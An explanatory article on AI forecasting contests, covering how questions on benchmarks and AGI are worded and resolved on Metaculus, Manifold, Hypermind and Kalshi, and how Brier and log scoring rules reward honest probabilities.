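# Forecasting AI progress in open contests: how predictions are written, scored and settled, and how well they have done

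## What an AI forecasting contest is and how it runs

In an AI forecasting contest, people give probabilities for future developments in AI, and the organisers later score them on how much probability they gave to what happened. The questions are about things that can be checked later, such as the best score on a programming test, the revenue of the leading AI companies, or the risk level a developer assigns to its own model. Websites, research institutes and betting markets all run such contests. Some pay entrants, and others offer only a place on a public ranking.

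People want AI forecasts largely for planning. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers have to decide what to prepare for, and that depends heavily on when they expect powerful systems to arrive. The available forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, looked at forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for a stricter standard, machines that outperform humans at every task. Definitions explain part of the gap, but the review also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation,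 often reach very different conclusions. It listed a shortage of resolved forecasts, meaning those whose outcome somebody has declared, as one of the field's weaknesses.

A forecasting contest gives a planner choosing between two experts a record to compare, where otherwise there would be little to go on except credentials and confidence. If one expert's probabilities for the past three years of test scores were consistently better than another's, that is some reason to give her view of the next three more weight. Funders concerned with AI risk have paid for such records. In March 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $121,124 for an AI forecasting tournament under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021). Even good forecasts are of limited use to a planner. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official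 who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and they would rather see agencies prepare for several futures than plan around one date.

### Probability forecasts

A plain prediction states that something will happen, such as an AI model scoring 90% on some test this year. It turns out right or wrong, but the forecaster doesn't have to say how sure she is. In a probability forecast, she gives the event a probability, say 70%. A single outcome can't refute that forecast, because she also allowed a 30% chance that the event wouldn't happen. Checking her probabilities takes many forecasts. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability will happen.

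People can forecast an event well by giving accurate odds, even when nobody can predict the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, uses the example of a coin toss, where anyone can state the odds even though nobody can say how the coin will land.

When the answer is a number or a date, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible values. For example, a forecaster predicting the best score on a test at the end of the year might put her median at 88% and half of her probability between 82% and 92%. The share of her distribution above 90%, a little under 40% in this case, is also her answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the score will reach 90%. On Metaculus, entrants draw the distribution by shaping one or more bell curves with a slider, and for yes-or-no questions they type in a probability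 between 0.1% and 99.9%. In a 2021 contest on another platform, Hypermind, the software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which may have made entrants look more certain than they were.

### The life of one question

Many AI questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model's score is the share it solves. Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, which is the best score any system has reached. Even the current best score can be hard to establish. When AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran a forecasting survey at the end of 2024, it gave 35% as the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench. The US government's AI safety institute had already measured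 45%, as the organisers later acknowledged in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025).

Benchmark X is an imaginary set of programming problems on which the best published score in early January is 72%. Somebody wants to ask, "Will any AI model score at least 90% on benchmark X by 31 December?"

She first drafts the resolution criteria, which state what will count as Yes, by what date and according to what source. She names the benchmark's official leaderboard as the source. On Metaculus any registered user can propose a question. Volunteer moderators review it, typically within a week or two, and send it back if it is not ready, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, that a genuine clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit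 a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The question about benchmark X does much better, though a moderator might still ask what happens if the leaderboard goes offline.

The question then gets an open date, a close date and a resolution date. Its author can still change the wording while it is "upcoming", before the open date. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after that because they could change the meaning of forecasts people have already made. Forecasting stops on the close date. The resolution date is when the organisers expect to know the answer, and on Metaculus it is often just a guess. For example, the question about benchmark X might open on 15 January and close at the end of 31 December, with three people entering.

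| Date | News | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Question opens; best score is 72% | 40% | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| 20 May | A new model scores 81% | 60% | 15% | 75% | 60% |
| 1 November | Still 81%, two months left | 35% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| 30 December | The leaderboard lists a score of 91% | 97% | 15% | 98% | 97% |

Ana and Chloe update as news comes in. Ben forecasts once and never returns, so his 15% stands all year.

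The last column is an aggregate forecast, which combines many forecasts into one. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so entries like Ben's gradually lose influence. This aggregate is often more accurate than any individual entrant because people's errors tend to cancel out, though not when the group as a whole errs in the same direction. Because entrants may be tempted to copy a good aggregate, many Metaculus tournaments hide it for a time after a question opens.

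In early January, an administrator checks the leaderboard, finds the 91% and resolves the question as Yes. Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus, not the people who write them. If the maintainers had withdrawn the benchmark in August, the administrators could have annulled the question, and nobody would have received a score.

Scoring turns each person's forecasts into a number. Since the answer was Yes, Chloe scores better than Ana, and Ana better than Ben. With a well-chosen formula, all three get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Organisers differ over which forecasts count. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, as its *Scores FAQ* explains, so Ben's 15% counts against him all year. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), an annual contest from a popular blog, used the forecasts standing on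 17 January to rank entrants and divide $10,000. Under that rule, only the first row of the table would matter. A single question is very little evidence of who forecasts well, so contests add up scores over dozens of questions.

### Kinds of contest

The main forms differ in who may enter and what an entrant stands to gain.

**Ranking platforms.** Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the platform had collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over 12 years. It also covers AI programs that enter as forecasters. People earn a public track record and medals, and tournaments also pay them a share of a prize pool, with larger shares for higher scores. An early tournament devoted to AI, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with 90 questions and $50,000 in prizes.

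Hypermind lets clients put questions to a panel of hundreds of vetted forecasters and rewards them only for performance, according to its *Usage & Benefits*. In August 2021 a machine-learning research group used the platform for a contest on four benchmarks, which the group's leader describes in *AI forecasting one year in*. Entrants forecast what the best result on each benchmark would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prize money, split across the four dates with more on the later ones. Another Hypermind contest from the same period, Arising Intelligence 2022, ranked 146 people, as one of them reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective*.

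In a **prediction market**, entrants buy and sell contracts instead of stating probabilities. A contract pays, say, 100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract on benchmark X costs 67 and an entrant thinks Yes is 80% likely, she expects to gain 13 by buying it, and her purchase pushes the price up. The price is an aggregate forecast, and profit replaces a score. The two largest markets that use real money are Kalshi and Polymarket. Hypermind (2026) dates both to around 2020 and draws on a data set of 347,373 Kalshi markets and 9,222 Polymarket ones. AI is a small part of both platforms. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency make up roughly nine-tenths of what Polymarket offers, and sport alone may account for 75–90% of the money traded on Kalshi.

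Other markets use play money. On Manifold, users write the questions themselves. According to an older description on the EA Forum, each user started with 500 units of a currency that could be converted into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Reputation is probably the more important reward, and Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls such money a reputation system in disguise. Hypermind's public market, open since May 2014, also uses play money but pays its best traders a total of a few thousand euros a year. Hypermind compared this market with Kalshi and Polymarket and found about equal accuracy, but the company has an interest in the result, and the three markets have listed very few identical questions.

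**Invited tournaments and panels** use a chosen group of forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, it rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Superforecasters, in the strict sense, are generalists who were accurate on short-run questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics. Many people use the word more loosely. When the write-up of the 2021 Hypermind contest called the forecaster Eli Lifland a superforecaster, he replied that he was not one in the strict sense.

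A domain expert is someone who specializes in the subject of the question. A specialist in nuclear war therefore counts as an expert in such a tournament, but not as a domain expert on AI. Only 23 or 24 of the experts gave dates for the arrival of an advanced AI system, and nine of those were domain experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025 as a monthly survey planned to last three years. The institute lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for comparison. As questions resolve, it intends to work out which individuals and which kinds of expert were most accurate.

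AI Digest's survey on the year 2025 was open to anyone from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Every question was optional, and 421 people responded. The prize was a place on a leaderboard, under the respondent's own name if they wished. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the survey's aggregate forecast as the median of the forecasters' own medians. A second survey, on 2026, closed on 25 January 2026.

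The respondents behind that aggregate came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Taking the median of their forecasts removes individual errors but not any bias the respondents share.

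## Writing a question about AI that can be settled

Organisers can score a forecast only if they can later establish what happened, and that depends largely on wording chosen months or years earlier. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. They had not defined "regularly sells" or "restaurant", and near the deadline they needed an arbiter to decide what the terms meant, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Claims about AI products have the same problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could refer to a press release, a testing permit or the first paying passenger in one of the company's driverless taxis, events that might come months apart.

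### From a vague claim to a question

The claim "AI will soon do most programming" could mean that AI systems write most new code, that they can do most of what programmers do now, or that companies employ far fewer programmers. A question writer has to choose between these readings, since they could come true years apart.

Suppose she chooses ability, and measures it with the imaginary benchmark X from the previous section, where the best score so far is 72%. "Most" would normally mean more than half, but AI has already passed that mark on this benchmark, so she needs a higher threshold. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which AI programs write forecasting questions. Their instructions to those programs can also guide people. They tell the programs to choose the threshold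 whose outcome is most uncertain, even if it isn't a round number. Ideally, a reasonable forecaster would put the probability of reaching it between 30% and 70%. That is sensible advice for a contest meant to separate good forecasters from bad ones, though a planner may care more about an event with a 3% chance.

Small changes in a threshold can matter a great deal near the top of a scale. *Best practices for question writing* points out that machines may be able to do 99.999% of jobs much earlier than 100%, because a few odd jobs may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. It also settles on a threshold of 90% for benchmark X, because if some of the problems have faulty answer keys, a threshold of 100% would mostly test whether anyone had fixed them.

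A question needs specific dates instead of a word like "soon". Bosse and colleagues ask for a start date and a deadline, with a time zone, so that everyone knows which events are eligible. The writer also has to say which event must fall between the dates, because a developer might test a model on 20 December and announce the score on 29 December, and the benchmark's maintainers might not list it until 4 January.

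The question writer also has to decide whose reported score counts. Developers usually publish first, but they choose the testing conditions and have a commercial interest in a high number. Official leaderboards publish later but test models more uniformly. The source also has to exist by the deadline. Bosse and colleagues warn against questions such as whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", since nobody knows whether such a report will appear in time or contain that figure. The writer also has to decide whether the source's number is final even if it is wrong. Unless the writer specifies otherwise, Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the true answer and that the named source is only a way to find it.

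Companies sometimes publish scores for models that nobody outside the company can use. A question that counts these models measures what developers have built, while one that excludes them measures what customers can get and also requires forecasters to predict when companies will release their models. Either choice is defensible, but forecasters need to know which one the writer made.

The same model can score differently depending on its tools, number of attempts and budget. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any given problem on a single attempt. With five independent attempts, of which only one must succeed, its chance rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, which is enough to pass the 90% threshold. More money buys more attempts and longer reasoning, so the criteria should either cap spending or state that there is no cap. Memorised answers are harder to rule out. *Long list of AI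 questions* warns that GPT-4's training data may have contained benchmark questions and answers, in which case its scores would reveal little about its reasoning. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so picking a benchmark with secret or regularly replaced problems is probably better than adding a rule against memorisation that nobody can enforce.

Finally, she needs to plan for the source going offline or changing. Her headline is now "Will a publicly available AI model score at least 90% on benchmark X between 15 January and 31 December 2027?" The full criteria, which can serve as a checklist for other questions, might look like this.

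| Choice | Wording for benchmark X |
|---|---|
| Event | The official leaderboard lists an AI model's score on version 1 of benchmark X |
| Threshold | 90.0% or more, before any rounding |
| Dates | The listing appears between 00:00 UTC on 15 January 2027 and 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027 |
| Who may report | Only the benchmark's maintainers, from their own tests |
| Unreleased models | A model counts only if the public can use it, free or paid, by the deadline |
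| Tools | The model may run code but may not search the internet |
| Attempts | One submitted answer per problem |
| Spending | No limit |
| Source offline | Administrators use the last archived copy from before the deadline |
| Source changed | Scores on later versions do not count; if the maintainers stop testing models on version 1 before any qualifies, administrators annul the question |

Even this leaves gaps. The maintainers might correct a score in February, for instance, and the writer would have to decide whether the correction matters. Metaculus suggests moving such details into fine print below the main criteria. It also rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, so a writer can't cover every complication by adding another condition to check.

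### What a checkable criterion leaves out

The finished question is easy to settle, but it differs greatly from the original claim. A model could score 90% on short, self-contained problems and still be poor at maintaining a large program over several months. AI systems could also take over most programming while developers lose interest in benchmark X and stop submitting models.

Questions that are easy to check tend to have this fault. To settle a question in 15 minutes, an administrator has to rely on something people already count or publish, such as scores, prices and announcements. Usefulness is much harder to look up. *Best practices for question writing* describes two ways the gap can spoil a question. In one, an event meets the wording but has nothing to do with what the writer had in mind. For example, a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab might come out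 Yes if the United States nationalised Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, because Ford also had a division researching self-driving cars.

The answer to a question can also depend on something much less interesting than its subject. The answer to a question about when AI will play the game Angry Birds at a superhuman level depended on whether anyone competent would try, rather than on how well machines reason about physics, because few researchers were entering the yearly Angry Birds competition. Similarly, the answer to a question about the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 in 2020 depended on whether OpenAI would decide to build a new one.

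Company statements are even easier to check than scores. Metaculus ran the question "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which resolved as No. That outcome shows how OpenAI chose to describe GPT-5, but it is only weak evidence of what the model could do. In its checklist for moderators, Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague ones.

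Metaculus recommends replacing a vague question with several specific ones. For programming, a writer might ask about benchmark X, programmers' employment, and the share of new code that AI writes at a few large companies. If all of these measures move together, the vague claim is probably coming true. If they don't, someone still has to judge which matters most, because resolution criteria can't determine that.

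### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus' best-known AI question uses a handful of tests to define a very broad idea. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, with a closing date of 1 January 2200. An early version of the text was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus later changed the term to "weakly general AI", which matched the criteria better. According to the early text, the author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, with a "somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question about machines matching people in an adversarial test. He chose four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

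- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to work out which is which. They can ask about anything, so the machine can't prepare for a fixed list of questions.
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as a data set called Winogrande. These problems involve ambiguous words. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs everyday knowledge to see that "it" is the trophy.
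- **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed. The limit makes it harder to pass by memorising old papers.
- **Learning a game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game rarely rewards the player, so a program has to explore for long stretches without knowing whether it is doing well.

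A single "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress during the game. The author added this condition to exclude four specialised programs bundled together. But it doesn't clearly exclude one model trained on exactly these four tasks that is no better than its rivals at anything else.

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for humanlike chatbots that the inventor Hugh Loebner launched in 1990. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the 2018 finals, which had four judges, four chatbots and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a chatbot had to fool half the judges, and none ever did. In 2019 the organisers dropped the judged format and let members of the public talk to chatbots, knowing that they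 were chatbots. By 2020 the contest was defunct, so the last contest of the kind the criterion describes took place more than a year before the question opened.

A test "of the type" that would win the prize is still possible, but somebody has to organise it, and a developer has to enter a suitable system. Ordinary chatbots would do badly, however capable they are, because their answers would identify them as machines. A judge could ask for the exact population of Norway, which few people know, or for instructions for making a chemical weapon, which a commercial chatbot is likely to refuse in a recognisable way. For a model to pass, its developer would have to train it to hide its knowledge and drop its usual style, and there is little commercial reason to do so.

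This largely explains why the question stayed open after people began to claim that AI had met most of its criteria. By March 2025 a trader on the play-money market Manifold had declared every task done except the Turing test and the unified system. Another trader replied that no program had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard. The SAT criterion is similarly hard to check. It requires a high score from a system whose training data contained fewer than ten exams, and usually only the developer can know what the data contained. One system also has to meet all four criteria, so separate successes by different models don't settle the question.

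In October 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median date of 3 September 2027. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Those dates were still possible because the criteria set the answer as the date on which the system's capabilities first became public, so a ruling in 2027 could give an answer in 2026. Some of the 25% may also come from people who haven't updated their forecasts.

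### Demonstration, statement or committee

Metaculus also has a more demanding question about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its text. Again, a single unified system must meet every requirement. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car or an equivalent. It must average 90% on a large question-and-answer data set by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, with only one answer per problem.

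The question can settle in any of three ways, whichever comes first:

1. somebody directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria;
2. a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them;
3. a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decides by majority vote that a system qualifies.

A demonstration gives outsiders the most to check, but it is expensive. Someone has to run a long Turing test and a robotics trial on the same system, and neither a developer nor Metaculus has an obvious reason to pay for both. Capable systems could exist for years before anyone ran both tests on one.

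Settling a question by a developer's statement takes almost no effort and draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, but the developer gains from the publicity. Requiring the statement to be "credible" offers some protection, though the outcome then depends again on an administrator's judgement.

The committee can decide even when nobody has run the tests and no developer has made a claim. This is the most flexible arrangement and the hardest to forecast, because entrants have to guess how three people will interpret the evidence. The author has one vote and picks the other two members, so he needs to persuade only one of them. In the weakly general question, a committee with the same make-up decides only if people disagree about whether a system qualifies. That question closes in 2200, so it could easily still be open after its author dies. Both arrangements depart from Metaculus' usual rule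 that only its administrators settle questions.

Any one of these routes is enough, so the easiest one sets the real standard. A forecaster who thinks a developer will make a bold claim in 2028 should give an earlier date than one who expects to wait until a system can assemble the model Ferrari. Even a system that meets every criterion may fall short of what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76% in April 2026, but only a handful of people had traded on it, and its author will settle it by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

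### Two market designs

People look closely at a question's wording when money or reputation is at stake. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve Yes if AI had reached that point by then and "industry experts" agreed. In March 2025 the market price implied a 29% chance of Yes.

Traders soon asked what this meant. One objected that industry experts would exaggerate what their own products could do, and compared them to car salesmen. Others asked what would happen if nobody ran the Turing test, or if the experts were split. The author replied that he would choose Yes if he thought a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed, and that he would use common sense to judge whether there was a consensus. He didn't name the experts or plan a poll. He also wrote that he expected AI to reach weak AGI but was betting on No, because he doubted that the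 experts would recognise it. He therefore stood to gain if he settled the question as No.

The market's description also linked to Metaculus' question about weakly general AI. One trader bet on No because of that question's requirements for Montezuma's Revenge and a unified system, although the market author's replies suggested that neither would decide the outcome. Traders who seemed to disagree about AI may have been forecasting different events, and the 29% averaged over their interpretations.

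Kalshi took the opposite approach in a contract on which company will have the best coding model. The contract uses LiveBench, a public benchmark whose maintainers regularly rewrite the problems so that models can't rely on memorised answers. LiveBench's "Coding Average" combines tasks that involve writing code with tasks that involve completing existing code. Under the terms in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, the winner is the company whose model ranks first on that average at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date, here 31 December 2026. Each winning share pays $1. If companies tie for first place, Kalshi divides the dollar between them and rounds down to a whole cent. Kalshi ignores later corrections to the leaderboard. The rules listed in Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* also bar LiveBench's staff and anyone with material inside information from trading.

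Nobody needs to consult experts to settle this contract, but Kalshi may determine the payouts itself if it can't establish a result on the day. Other markets handle such details differently. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model for coding* used the same LiveBench average at the end of 2025. In a tie, the company that came first alphabetically would win, and the market would stay open if the leaderboard was offline.

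Kalshi's rules are precise about which model leads the leaderboard, but that model may not be the best at coding. The contract pays the same whether the lead is a hundredth of a point or ten points, and a better model doesn't count if LiveBench's maintainers haven't tested it by 10:00. Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a report from late August, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about two points behind. Seven of the eight members of a forecasting panel thought the missing "Codex" version of GPT-5.6, from OpenAI's model line for programming, was most likely to change the market. Much of the forecast therefore depended on one company's release plans, as with Dota 2.

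The list of possible winners was incomplete too. Kalshi offered contracts on nine companies, and none would pay out if another company came first. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth at the time with 82.47 points, and the panel gave unlisted companies a combined 9.5% chance of winning. An "any other company" option would have let traders bet on that outcome directly.

Kalshi's design is the better model for a contest organiser who has to rank entrants, because a ranking means little if people can reasonably dispute the outcomes. Someone who wants to know whether AI can replace programmers would learn little from either market.

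### Letting AI write the questions

A contest needs many questions, and wording them carefully takes time. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that automates most of the work. They gave it 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles, along with written explanations of revenue forecasts for 500 large American companies. For each seed, an AI agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials, models without web access had invented sources or asked about events whose dates had already changed. A second agent expanded the rough questions into 14,073 full drafts with background and resolution criteria.

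Other agents then rated each draft. The system kept a question only if it received the top mark for quality, the top mark for lack of ambiguity, and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could settle it. After the system also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine. All were yes-or-no questions due to be settled by the end of 2025.

The researchers estimate that about 96% of the system's questions are unambiguous and verifiable. They paid an expert forecaster to settle a random sample of 100 questions by hand, who found three that should be annulled. For two of these, the source named in the criteria did not publish the necessary data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The researchers used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before seeing the data. With three failures in 100, this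 gives an expected failure rate of (3 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 3.9%, and a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

Bosse and colleagues compare this with Metaculus, where administrators have historically annulled about 8% of questions, and conclude that their system does better. The evidence is weak, because the Metaculus rate lies inside their interval and Metaculus also hosts questions that run for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. In a separate, less favorable check, outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They considered another 25 trivial or uninteresting. The annulment rate doesn't measure that second fault, because dull questions can still be settled.

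The system also tended to write too many questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. The answer was almost always No because such institutions move slowly, so a forecaster who noticed the pattern could do well without studying each case. Organisers who use automatic drafts would be wise to check for similar patterns before publishing a set.

None of this tests the system on AI questions in particular. The researchers sorted the 1,499 questions into 12 topics, none of which was about AI. The largest was regulation and policy, and others included court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza. The researchers suggest AI development as one field that a later version could focus on.

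## Scoring a single forecast

Once an administrator has settled the question about benchmark X, the organisers apply a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a score from each entrant's forecast and the outcome. Entrants usually know the rule in advance and try to score well under it, so a badly chosen rule can distort the forecasts as well as the ranking.

Much of the theory grew out of weather forecasting, where forecasters issue probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers turned the theory into a systematic method during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

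### Yes-or-no questions

Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to Yes, and let o be 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Her Brier score is

(p − o)².

A perfect forecast earns 0, the worst possible forecast earns 1, and 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Her log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln p after a Yes and ln(1 − p) after a No. The best possible score is 0, and there is no worst score, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Reversing the sign gives log loss, which is easier to compare with the Brier score because lower is better for both. Log loss is measured in nats, and a 50% forecast has a log loss of 0.69 nats whatever the outcome.

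Here is how forecasts of 70% and 95% on benchmark X would fare.

| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log loss if Yes | Log loss if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

If a model reaches the threshold, a forecast of 95% scores better than one of 70% under both rules. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and enters 95% to look bold worsens her expected score. Her expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27, and her expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 0.93.

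Metaculus shows entrants a rescaled log score, called the Baseline score, in which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, a 70% forecast gains 48 points if the answer is Yes and loses 74 if it is No. The rescaling makes scores easier to read, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that a linear change of this kind leaves a proper score proper and the ranking unchanged.

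### Why both rules reward honesty

The standard account of these rules is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery that became a journal article in 2007. They call a rule proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting anything other than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report makes her expected score worse.

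Both the Brier and log scores are strictly proper, and the proofs are short. Let q be the probability she believes and p the probability she reports. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. Expanding the expected score gives q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from her uncertainty, which she can't avoid, and the second is the amount that misreporting adds. For the bold forecaster above, the terms are 0.21 and 0.0625.

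Her expected log loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Here the derivative is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The denominator is always positive, so the derivative again changes sign only at p = q, where the loss is lowest.

These results concern averages, and a single outcome can easily favour a worse forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, encountered this problem when he trained small language models to forecast. The correct probability that a die will land on six is 1/6, but if it lands on six, a forecast of 100% scores better. His models learned better when he scored them against prices from a busy prediction market, which are less affected by this kind of luck than outcomes are.

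Counting right and wrong calls, as many people would, is a simpler way to judge forecasters, but it doesn't reward them for reporting the exact probability they believe. A forecast counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, so someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to be right 70% of the time whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report maximises her expected score but is not the only report that does. If she wants attention, she can report 99% without expecting a lower score, and the organisers learn only which side of 50% she is on.

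Scoring each forecaster by the probability she assigned to the outcome makes things worse, because this rule isn't proper even in the weaker sense. Under it, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 after a Yes and 0.2 after a No. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six, where an honest 17% scores 0.72 on average and 5% scores 0.80. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at 0% or 100%, and a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%.

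### Where the Brier and log scores part

For forecasts between about 20% and 80%, the two rules rarely lead to different conclusions. They differ most when an event happens that forecasters thought very unlikely.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one group of entrants gave a 2.3% chance to an AI achievement that later happened, and another gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Their log losses are 3.77 and 2.45 nats. The gap between their Brier scores is 1.3 times the gap that forecasts of 50% and 60% would produce for an event that happened. The gap between their log losses is seven times the gap those same forecasts would produce.

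This matters for AI because the best score on a benchmark may not move for months and then rise ten points on the day a company releases a model. Most forecasters would have given such a jump a low probability beforehand, and the useful difference between them is whether they said 2% or 9%. Under the Brier rule, small differences on ordinary questions can easily outweigh that one. In a note on its scoring system, Metaculus says it uses log scores mainly because it wants to forecast consequential "tail events", and log scores are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

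The same sensitivity makes overconfidence risky. Going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to something that happens loses 6.9 nats, about as much as she would lose on ten forecasts of 50%. One such mistake can determine her rank in a contest of a few dozen questions.

Scoring rules can also be understood through the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose one official can spend 3 to prevent a loss of 100 if an event occurs. She should do so if the probability is above 3%. Another official would have to spend 60 to prevent the same loss, so he should act only above 60%. If the event happens, a forecast of 2.3% would have led both to skip their precautions, while a forecast of 8.6% would have led only the second to do so. Gneiting and Raftery, building on a theorem by Mark Schervish,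 show that under mild conditions every proper rule for yes-or-no questions adds up the losses of imaginary decision-makers like these. The rules differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold.

When the event happens, everyone whose threshold c lies between p and 1 has failed to act, and each loses 1 − c. These losses add up to the Brier score, (1 − p)², if every threshold has a weight of 2, and to the log loss, −ln p, if each has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). The log loss puts almost nine times as much weight on a threshold of 3% as on one of 50%. It therefore suits readers who can easily take precautions against unlikely disasters, as in much planning for AI risk. The Brier score's even weighting is probably closer to what a company needs when deciding whether to build a product around next year's models.

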